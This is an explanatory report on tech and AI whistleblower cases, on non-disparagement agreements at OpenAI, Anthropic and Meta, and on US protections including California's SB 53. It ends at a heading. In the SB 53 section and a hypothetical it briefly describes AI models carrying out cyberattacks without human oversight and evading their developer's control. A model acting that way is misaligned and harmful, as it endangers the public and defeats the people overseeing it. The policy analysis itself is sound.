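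Zatko had been Twitter's head of security, so the company could hardly argue that he was too junior to know. Its chief executive, Parag Agrawal, instead called the complaint a "false narrative" and said that Twitter had dismissed Zatko for poor performance. The Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had paid him about $7 million in a settlement weeks before he complained. The settlement barred him from speaking publicly about the company but allowed him to complain to the government and testify to Congress, and he did both. The press still got the complaint from a congressional source, just as CBS had got Haugen's letters to the SEC, so what an insider sends to Congress will probably become public.

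Zatko testified in the Senate that September. Musk, who was trying to back out of buying Twitter, used the complaint in his lawsuit, then bought the company in October.

### Jack Poulson, Sophie Zhang and Suchir Balaji

On 1 August 2018 The Intercept, a news site, reported from leaked documents that Google was building a censored search engine for China under the name Dragonfly. Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist who had not leaked the documents, spent about a month asking for an explanation inside the company, according to AIWI, and then resigned. In September he wrote to a Senate committee that the project included a blacklist containing the term "human rights" and a prototype that would let a Chinese partner company look up people's searches by phone number.

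The press had already reported much of this, so Poulson was mainly confirming it. The person who leaked the documents was anonymous, but Poulson spoke under his own name, so senators could question him. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended Dragonfly that October as an experiment, and in July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had ended it. AIWI says that Poulson's advocacy contributed to ending the project. The original leak and a protest letter that about 1,400 employees signed presumably contributed too, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

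Sophie Zhang was a data scientist at Facebook who looked for fake accounts and fake engagement. Facebook dismissed her in September 2020, citing her performance. On her last day she posted a long internal memo, which someone passed to BuzzFeed News, and in April 2021 she told her story to the Guardian under her own name. She said Facebook was slow to stop politicians from using fake accounts in countries that got little attention from the American press, and that it took almost a year to act against a network that promoted the president of Honduras. Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities and had taken down more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts.

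Zhang had found the Honduran network herself, so she knew when she reported it and how long her managers took to act. Those facts were not public, so her account was a disclosure even though she mostly talked about her own job. Facebook could check her dates against its records. The Guardian said it had seen extensive internal documents, so its readers did not have to rely on her memory alone.

Suchir Balaji spent nearly four years as a researcher at OpenAI and left in August 2024. That October he told the New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law by training its models on copyrighted text from the web. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the blog post in which Balaji made his case. American law permits some unauthorised copying as "fair use", and courts consider, among other things, whether the copy harms the market for the original.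 Balaji argued that ChatGPT did cause such harm, because it could replace sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and had already reduced Stack Overflow's traffic. He also proposed a mathematical way to link a model's output to its training data.

OpenAI replied that it trains on publicly available data and that fair use and long-standing precedents protect this practice. Many copyright lawyers agree with OpenAI, and Balaji was not a lawyer. He used no confidential information in his argument. Copyright holders had already sued OpenAI over the same practice, and Ed Newton-Rex had made a similar argument when he left the AI company Stability AI in 2023. Balaji was therefore a public critic, but his accusation that one company broke one law was much more specific than anything Coxon said.

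Balaji may have had evidence as well. In November 2024 lawyers for the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, named him in a court filing as someone likely to have relevant documents. He died that month. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

### Documents compared with memory

| Person | Evidence | Recipients | Alleged wrongdoing | Company's answer | Outcome |
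|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen | Tens of thousands of copied documents | SEC, Congress, press | Misleading investors about known harms | She was too junior and misread the research | Congressional hearings; the SEC would not comment |
| Krupski | 100 gigabytes of copied files | SEC, NHTSA, a short-seller, press | Ignoring safety complaints; poor data protection | He took the data unlawfully | Police search; court victories; small damages |
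| Zatko | A complaint with internal reports attached | SEC, FTC, Justice Department, Congress | Misleading regulators about security | He performed poorly and his account was false | Senate hearing |
| Poulson | His word, after others had leaked documents | Managers, Senate, press | Helping censorship and surveillance | Dragonfly was an experiment | Google ended the project |
| Zhang | Her account of her own work, and some documents | Managers, colleagues, press | Slow action against political manipulation | It disagreed about its priorities | Press coverage; no known penalty for Facebook |
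| Balaji | A legal and mathematical argument | Press, public | Copyright infringement | Training is fair use | Possible use of his files in a lawsuit |

When people disclosed internal documents, the company had to respond to what the documents showed. Facebook did not say that Haugen's documents were fake, and it had to explain its own figures. Leaked documents also first brought Dragonfly to the public's attention. In a more recent AI case, from August 2025, reporters obtained a 200-page Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. If a former employee had described the same policy from memory, Meta could have said that she had misunderstood it.

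A regulator also needs evidence it can use. An investigator who is told only that "managers ignored the complaints" must first obtain them, while one who receives 2,400 complaints can sort them by model and date.

But documents can mislead, because the person who copies them chooses which ones to take. A reader of Haugen's files couldn't see the studies she had left behind. That is one reason to hear the company's reply even when the documents are real.

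Documents also increase the legal risk. Tesla asked a court for an injunction over files and got a search for devices, and neither would make much sense against someone who had only their memory of the information. Copying can also help a company identify its source, especially if only a few people have opened the file. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages and documents to identify employees who could have known the information.

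Speaking from memory is less risky than copying documents, but confidentiality agreements usually cover that too, and companies can use other contract terms against a critic, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Copying does not always lead to a lawsuit. Facebook did not sue Haugen, who had taken far more than Zhang and whose lawyers said that federal law protected her.

An insider who can reach a regulator with the power to demand evidence has a middle course. Suppose the engineer whose managers hid a failed test remembers the report's title and date. She can tell the regulator what to ask for and leave the report where it is. The regulator then gets it from the company, along with the reports she didn't know about. This approach fails if the regulator isn't interested, has no authority over AI testing, or asks so slowly that someone deletes the report first.

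Outsiders can sometimes check a whistleblower's claim without internal documents. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, warned the FTC and senators in 2024 that the company's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. Anybody could check this by typing in a request. Microsoft changed some of its safety features, and AIWI reports that Jones still works there. Outsiders could not check a model this way if the company ran it only internally.

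### The cases nobody hears about

All of these people became known, so their cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. AIWI found more than 70 cases of whistleblowing at AI and technology companies and has published 22, all from public information. It reports that all six named cases had an impact on the company. But it counts public scrutiny as an impact, and a case that nobody scrutinised would not have been on the list.

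An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 insiders report a danger and 100 of them get their company to change something. Half of the successes become public, because a recall or a hearing makes news, but only 1% of the failures do. The public then hears of 50 successes and 9 failures, and concludes that about 85% of whistleblowers succeed, when the true figure is 10%.

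The bias can also work in the opposite direction, since successful internal reports rarely become public. Comparing accusations backed by documents with those based on memory is also unreliable, because editors are much more willing to print a serious accusation if they have seen a document. Some insiders who had only their memory may have been turned down by several newspapers and given up, which would leave their cases out of the comparison.

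## Contracts that forbid criticism

Some insiders never go public because they have promised not to criticise the company. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement would have allowed Zoë Hitzig's essay against advertising in ChatGPT, which revealed no secrets, but a non-disparagement clause would have forbidden it because such clauses also cover opinions and public facts.

Whether the criticism is true also matters much less under a non-disparagement clause. A company that sues a critic for defamation loses if what she said was true, but to enforce the clause it only has to show that she made the kind of negative statement she had promised not to make.

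### OpenAI's exit agreement

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed on 17 May 2024 what OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, she wrote that the agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and that even acknowledging its existence would break it. The documents she obtained show how the arrangement worked:

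1. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vested as they worked.
2. When an employee left, OpenAI sent her a letter saying that she had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep her vested equity.
3. The release came with the lifelong ban on criticism and the ban on mentioning the agreement.
4. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, she could lose all of that equity.

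In practice she could have much less than 60 days. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) notes that threats to vested equity are fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

It is doubtful that a court would have enforced the agreement. A contract normally needs consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something, but OpenAI was offering employees equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that its earlier documents had always made the equity conditional on signing a release, but few people who join a company expect that release to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

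Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put at risk equity worth up to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth by his own account. He then wrote on an internet forum that he had given up the equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. The agreement barred anyone who signed it from describing it, so the first public account of its terms was always likely to come from someone who had refused to sign, or from a leak.

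Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the day after Piper's story. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote, in a post quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also said he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision and had not known about it.

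Piper published a second story on 22 May, with documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed one that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, and other executives had signed the letters and agreements sent to departing staff. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggest Altman did know. They show that he had approved the power to cancel equity. They are weaker evidence that he knew his managers were using it to obtain promises of silence, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

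His statement that OpenAI never took back any equity is probably true, but it is a weak defence, because OpenAI would not need to carry out a threat that persuaded nearly everyone to sign.

That same week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing clauses, except where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo was already free to criticise OpenAI, but now he no longer risked losing his equity for it. In June he and twelve others published the open letter on the right to warn, which asked all AI companies to stop using such clauses to suppress criticism about risk (Whistleblower Network News, *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*, 2024).

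### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's contracts raised another legal problem if they discouraged staff from talking to the government. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids anyone from impeding communication with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement over such communication, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The SEC has also penalised companies for the wording of their contracts without showing that it kept anyone quiet.

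In June 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) describes a letter that their side sent to the SEC's chairman in July. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

- required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities
- made them give up their right to a whistleblower reward
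- contained no exception in the non-disparagement clauses for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

If these descriptions are accurate, the complaint looks strong. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI was privately owned too, and the case shows that the rule is not limited to companies listed on a stock exchange.

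OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This only partly answers the complaint, because a cautious employee whose contract requires her to ask permission will probably do so even if a policy exempts her. The Post could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

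The rule would not have protected most criticism of OpenAI, because it covers only communications with the SEC about securities law. It would protect an engineer who told the SEC that her company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not if she wrote a newspaper article calling the tests inadequate.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such clauses and keep them secret. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to do, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

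Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum within days. He said Anthropic had never tied these clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. According to McCandlish, the company had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the clauses since 1 June, two weeks after Piper's first story. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

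McCandlish also said that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, disagreed, writing that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms, and that Anthropic had since released him from it. A later critic called McCandlish's remark a lie, but Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about Nanda's agreement.

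Anthropic's clauses were less coercive than OpenAI's, because severance is usually extra money and an employee who turned it down would keep everything she had already earned. But the secrecy left the public less informed in the same way. When former employees don't criticize a company, people may take that as a mild sign that it takes its promises seriously. If some of them have secretly agreed not to criticize it, their silence is much weaker evidence, and outsiders don't know to discount it.

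Anthropic's promise not to enforce the old clauses is also narrower than a release. It covers only concerns about safety, so a former employee who wanted to criticise the company's lobbying, for example, would have to guess whether the promise applied.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams helped run Facebook's global public policy from 2011 until the company, now called Meta, dismissed her in August 2017. The next month she signed a severance agreement that required disputes to go to arbitration and barred her from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta or its staff. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*.

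The book's unflattering portraits of executives are mostly criticism, while its accounts of internal dealings are disclosures, at least where the facts were not already public. Wynn-Williams repeats several of these accounts in her complaint in a later lawsuit. She alleges that Mark Zuckerberg was ready to give the Chinese Communist Party access to users' data in return for entry to the Chinese market, and that Facebook showed teenage girls advertisements for beauty products when they deleted selfies. She also accuses Joel Kaplan, her former manager, of sexual harassment. Meta has said that it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation at the time found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded.

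If Meta had sued Sarah Wynn-Williams for breach of confidence, it would have had to identify the secrets in her book. In a defamation case, it would have had to address whether each passage was true. The non-disparagement clause let Meta object to the whole book at once. Pixel Envy's *Meta Legal Action Forces Sarah Wynn-Williams to Sit Onstage in Silence* notes that Meta has also argued that the book was old news, which it could do without weakening its case under the clause.

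Meta began an emergency arbitration just before the book came out. The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that the company would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief, according to Insurance Journal. Wynn-Williams was not at the hearing. PPC Land reports that her lawyers say Meta sent the notice to an email address she had not used for years, although it had a current one.

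Gowen's order barred her from promoting the book and from making critical comments about Meta "to any person or entity", according to The Bookseller. It also required her to stop further publication as far as she could. It did not bind her publisher, which had never signed the severance agreement and went on selling the book.

The question in the arbitration over Sarah Wynn Williams's book *Careless People* was whether she had broken a contract, but a Meta spokesman said the ruling affirmed that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published" (The Irish Times, 2025). Her British lawyer, Ravi Naik, says there was "no finding that she said anything untrue" (Pan Macmillan's *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*), which is compatible with Meta's claim that she broke the agreement.

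In the arbitration, Meta is asking for $50,000 for each breach of the clause. The contract fixes this sum so that Meta does not have to prove its losses from each remark. Meta says it paid her $780,000 when she left, which is less than she would owe for sixteen breaches. In March 2026, Meta asked the arbitrator for a further $1,500 for each violation of the order.

The order has also affected what she does when she isn't talking about Meta. In May 2026 she sat on stage at the Hay Festival in Wales for an hour, without speaking or nodding, while two other people discussed technology. Meta objected to that appearance too, because the other panellists were critics of the company, according to *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026). Meta's position has some basis, since a silent author on a stage attracts press coverage that may sell books. But on that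 reading she could hardly appear in public. In a declaration quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court*, she says that Meta's interpretation extends even to "private speech in my own home".

On 25 June 2026 she sued Meta in federal court in California, asking the court to cancel both the order and the severance agreement. Her lawyers make five main arguments:

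- **Duress.** They say that Meta made her sign before she could claim back more than $300,000 she had spent on approved business expenses, and before she could keep health insurance for herself and her two children. She was still dealing with complications from a life-threatening childbirth. They add that Meta never paid the expenses.
- **Broken assurances.** Meta later said publicly that it would no longer force employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims, and she says that she relied on this.
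- **Arbitration law.** A 2022 federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault avoid some arbitration agreements.
- **Labour law.** They argue that the clauses are unfair labour practices.
- **Free speech.** They argue that the order violates the First Amendment.

The obvious difficulty with the free-speech argument is that the First Amendment restrains the government, and Meta can say that a private arbitrator was enforcing a private contract. Her lawyers answer that an arbitrator's order is effective only because courts enforce it. The duress argument depends more on the facts, which Meta disputes. The company says she accepted "a large severance payment" and is using the courts to sell books.

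Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that both sides argued before a federal judge in August. The order still applied on 4 December 2026, when *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted the former employee's essay about living under it: "You worry which word will produce the next legal letter."

### Limits in US law

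No general federal law bans non-disparagement clauses. Several narrower rules limit them, and each protects particular subjects, speakers or recipients.

| Rule | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (2011) | Communicating with the SEC about possible breaches of securities law | Statements to the press or the public |
| California's Silenced No More Act (in force since 2022) | Disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace | Criticism of lawful conduct |
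| Speak Out Act (2022, federal) | Speaking about alleged sexual harassment or assault, if the clause predates the dispute | Other subjects, and clauses agreed once a dispute has begun |
| *McLaren Macomb* (National Labor Relations Board, 2023) | Employees' rights to act together over pay and working conditions | Supervisors and managers |

The Speak Out Act stops courts from enforcing a non-disclosure or non-disparagement clause in a dispute about sexual harassment or assault, but leaves the rest of the contract in place. It applies only to clauses agreed before the dispute, so it does not cover severance agreements signed afterwards, as they often are.

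California's law goes further. It first covered harassment and discrimination, but now covers any workplace conduct that an employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. An employer that puts a non-disparagement clause in a separation agreement must state in it that the employee may still discuss such conduct. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least five business days to do so. These requirements don't apply to negotiated settlements of claims she has already filed, although other California rules still protect some statements about harassment and discrimination. The rules on separation agreements apply only to those signed from 2022 on, so they don't cover the one Wynn-Williams signed in 2017.

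In *McLaren Macomb*, a Michigan hospital had laid off eleven union members and offered them severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law in most private companies, ruled that merely offering such an agreement was illegal because it asked employees to give up rights guaranteed by law. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024, but on narrower grounds.

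In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of *McLaren Macomb*, but only the Board or a court can overturn the decision. For most of 2025 the Board had too few members to decide cases, and the decision still stood when the Board regained a quorum at the end of that year. A new majority may overturn it, just as *McLaren Macomb* overturned two Board decisions from 2020.

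In Wynn-Williams's complaint, her lawyers describe how she asked Kaplan to approve new staff and budgets, and twice say that she could not use her "own independent judgment". They probably included this because supervisors and managers are excluded from the protection she wants, and independent judgment is part of the legal test for a supervisor. As a director of global public policy, she has to show that she had little independent judgment to qualify for the protection.

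An engineer who signs a non-disparagement clause and then writes that her company is reckless would get little help from any of these rules. She isn't reporting to the SEC or describing harassment, and the recklessness may be legal. She might argue that safety at an AI company is a working condition, but that argument fits a hazard to employees, such as a blocked fire exit, better than a model that could endanger the public. An employee's freedom to make this kind of criticism would therefore depend mostly on whether the company had asked for a clause and, if so, whether it had promised not to enforce it.

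Even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet, because they may need a lawsuit to find out that it is unenforceable. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over the company's confidentiality agreements, told the Post that employers now sometimes think leaks cost them far more than litigation. An employer that thinks this has little reason to remove a clause that may be unenforceable.

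### Should companies be able to buy silence?

The best argument for non-disparagement clauses comes from settlements. Suppose an engineer says that her company dismissed her unfairly, and the company denies it. A trial would be slow and expensive for both. The company may pay her more if it knows that she won't criticize it publicly afterward, and she may prefer the money to the chance to complain. If the law banned these clauses, she might get a smaller settlement or none.

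A mutual non-disparagement clause can be worth more to a departing employee than the money she gets for signing, because it also stops the company from telling future employers that she was difficult. For the company, a defamation suit is not always an adequate substitute for the clause. Suits are slow, and a well-known company in the United States has to prove that the critic knew her statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

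This argument assumes that she consents freely, which is hard to believe of OpenAI's exit agreement. OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned, sometimes gave them a week to decide, and forbade them to talk about the terms. Anthropic's severance agreements were closer to a real sale. Wynn-Williams's case depends on whose account is right. If Meta paid her $780,000 that it did not owe her, the agreement was a sale. If it also held back her expenses and health insurance until she signed, it was threatening her with the loss of money and benefits she needed, much as OpenAI threatened its employees.

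Free consent alone doesn't show that such a contract is justified, because the people who would have heard the criticism have no part in the deal. Suppose the engineer would give up her right to criticise for as little as $50,000, and the company would pay up to $200,000. Any price in between leaves both of them better off, by $150,000 in total, so neither has a financial reason to refuse. But if her criticism would have saved the company's customers $5 million, the deal causes a net loss of $4.85 million.

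A reckless company has more reason than a careful one to pay former employees not to criticise it, because their criticism may lose it customers or attract an investigation. If companies bargained over each clause separately, the clauses would therefore tend to remove the criticism that the public most needs. Companies that put the same clause in every severance agreement weaken this effect, but only because they also silence people with minor complaints.

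Some former employees are wrong or vindictive, and an insider's unsupported opinion may tell the public little. Readers therefore have reason to be sceptical, but they can't assess criticism that a contract prevents them from hearing.

A secret, lifelong clause that an employee must sign to keep her own pay has almost no justification. A public, time-limited clause that settles a real dispute in return for new money is much easier to defend, especially if it lets her speak about risks to the public. Companies may reasonably object that almost any grievance at an AI company can be presented as a safety concern. "My manager ignored my test results," for example, is both. But a company can answer the unfair criticism that too wide an exception for public risks would allow, whereas if the exception is too narrow, the public may never learn that an employee had a warning to give.

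## What United States law protects

An engineer who has never signed a non-disparagement clause can tell a newspaper that her company is reckless without breaking a promise. But the company can usually dismiss her for it, even if her statement is lawful, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers.

Whistleblower laws rarely protect an employee who calls her company reckless in a newspaper. Most cover only reports of a violation of law made to a public authority or to someone in the company who can deal with the problem. The word "reckless" doesn't name a violation, and a newspaper is not one of those recipients. If Jacob Coxon had published his September posts and stayed at Anthropic, these laws would almost certainly not have stopped the company from dismissing him. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who publicly agreed with him while working there, were relying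 on Anthropic's tolerance.

California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. This might protect an engineer who campaigns for an AI safety bill, but is much less likely to protect her if she criticizes the product she works on.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. Under the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that it shows a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She doesn't have to be right. She must have told one of these recipients:

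- a government or law enforcement agency
- a person with authority over her
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation
- a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

The section protects employees even if reporting problems is part of their job, so a safety tester who reports a violation at a weekly meeting has the same protection as an engineer who calls the attorney general. It also covers employees whom the company only suspects of having reported a violation or of being about to report one. The company may not punish an employee for refusing to take part in something illegal, or because a family member blew the whistle.

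The list does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. Testimony at a public hearing can qualify without a subpoena. Even if Coxon had been an employee when he testified in New York, his testimony would not have qualified, because he described a danger and a bad habit of not checking code rather than a violation of law.

California makes motive easier to prove than in an ordinary dismissal case. The employee must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If a company dismisses an engineer a week after her report and cites missed deadlines, she doesn't have to prove that the deadlines were a pretext. Once she shows that the report probably contributed to the decision, the company must meet the higher standard in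 proving that it would have dismissed her for the deadlines alone.

Under one exception, the section does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. An engineer might give a regulator a report that proves a violation and also describes the company's test methods. The company could say that it dismissed her for revealing the methods. Read literally, the exception could remove protection from many reports that include documents, so she has good reason to take legal advice before handing anything over.

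### Dangers that break no law

The larger problem with section 1102.5 is that an AI company can do something dangerous without doing anything illegal. In a hypothetical example from *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a company's new model beats its rivals on many tests, but an internal evaluation finds that, with some coaxing, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency.

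Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether this company has broken the law. The United States has some very broad criminal statutes, and after a disaster an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction. But before the disaster, the employee would have trouble naming a law she had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken. If the company dismissed her, she might have no legal recourse, and knowing this in advance might keep her quiet.

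The law is often slow to catch up with technology. Bullock and Arnold's example is the file-sharing service Napster, which appeared in 1999. By the time courts had settled that its practices were illegal, other sites were using slightly different technology, and lower courts at first found those sites legal. The Supreme Court did not reverse those decisions until 2005.

Some existing laws protect workers who report dangers that break no law. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, and railway workers may report hazardous conditions. New York's general whistleblower law uses a similar standard for private employees. It also covers contractors and can apply to a danger to a single person, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An engineer in an AI company's New York office may therefore have better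 protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

Bullock and Arnold accept that there is a real risk that a disgruntled employee could use such a law to take her employer's secrets and call it a safety report. They propose limiting who can receive protected reports. A law that protects only confidential reports to officials and to people inside the company would not protect an employee who sent the same material to a competitor or a newspaper.

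### What SB 53 added

California closed part of the gap in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers". In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies probably now qualify in both categories because of newer models.

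SB 53 helps ordinary employees indirectly by creating new legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee who reports a breach of these duties to the government or her manager is reporting a violation of law, so section 1102.5 protects her. Before SB 53, an engineer who told the attorney general that her company had ignored its own safety framework was usually not reporting a violation of law, but now she is if the company is a large frontier developer.

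For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects a much smaller group. According to the text of the law in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "covered employee" is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI notes that this could include everyone who works on information security, because theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. It could also mean only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The narrower reading would probably not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining. Neither reading covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

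A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, because a model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
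- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some serious dangers. If criminals direct a model to attack hospitals, the attack has human oversight of a kind, so the second category doesn't apply. A model that gives fatal medical advice to hundreds of people on different days may never cause a single incident with more than 50 victims.

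The threshold is also hard to apply to an accident that is unlikely but would be very bad. Suppose a covered employee thinks a model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. The accident would easily pass the threshold, but the expected number of deaths is 20. The Act doesn't specify whether a 2% chance is "material", so before reporting she would have to guess how a court would rule.

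Bullock and Arnold's employee would still be in a difficult position. The damage, in the tens of millions of dollars, would be far below $1 billion, and people would probably be directing the attacks. Her best argument would be that the company misrepresented its tests. But the ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with their own frameworks. The company could reply that its tests had shown no risk that large.

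SB 53 protects covered employees who report such a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't protect public warnings, even about an imminent disaster.

Frontier developers may not enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel, send the reporter monthly updates and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter standard. An employee who reports honestly but with little evidence may therefore have no claim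 if the company identifies her and retaliates.

Lawyers disagree about what a whistleblower can win under California's new AI law. The Act lets a court award attorney's fees and order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. It mentions civil actions but doesn't list back pay, compensation or reinstatement. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects more litigation over this omission. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), written for employers, assumes that employees can sue for damages for any harm. The Institute for Law & AI reads the Act the same way. Luskin also notes that California already lets employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and she thinks this older rule may be more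 useful than the new one.

The fixed penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. Breaking the transparency rules can cost up to $1 million per violation. A damages award would deter retaliation much more than the fixed penalty, particularly if a court included the value of lost shares.

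### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

Under earlier drafts of SB 53, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could have qualified for protection, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protection to employees in safety roles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, confirms that the legislature removed contractors, and attributes the narrowing as a whole to "opposition concerns". The expert group whose report the bill was supposed to follow had recommended covering employees, contractors and third parties.

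Some of the bill's early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower definition threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected to the high threshold for harm, saying an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a particular risk would cause that much damage.

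Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise by saying that if too many people could use the protections, the number who used them unfairly would go "really high". AI companies had worried that insiders would reveal trade secrets and involve them in disputes. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called it a "very bold new step" because it protected reports about practices that may not break any law. He said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the organisations involved.

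Gandhi's concern about unfair claims is reasonable but a weak argument against covering contractors. SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, and California's public records law doesn't apply to reports that reach the attorney general, so a contractor who used the protection properly would not embarrass the company in public. Wiener's step was new for California's general employment law, although the aviation, car and rail industries already had similar rules, as the Public Press points out.

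Employees need reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists but don't have to prove it, so Rosenberg's objection overstates what they must show. A covered employee may report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, so the Public Press also goes too far when it reports that most protection begins only after someone has suffered harm. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are protected and doesn't limit what they may report.

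### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

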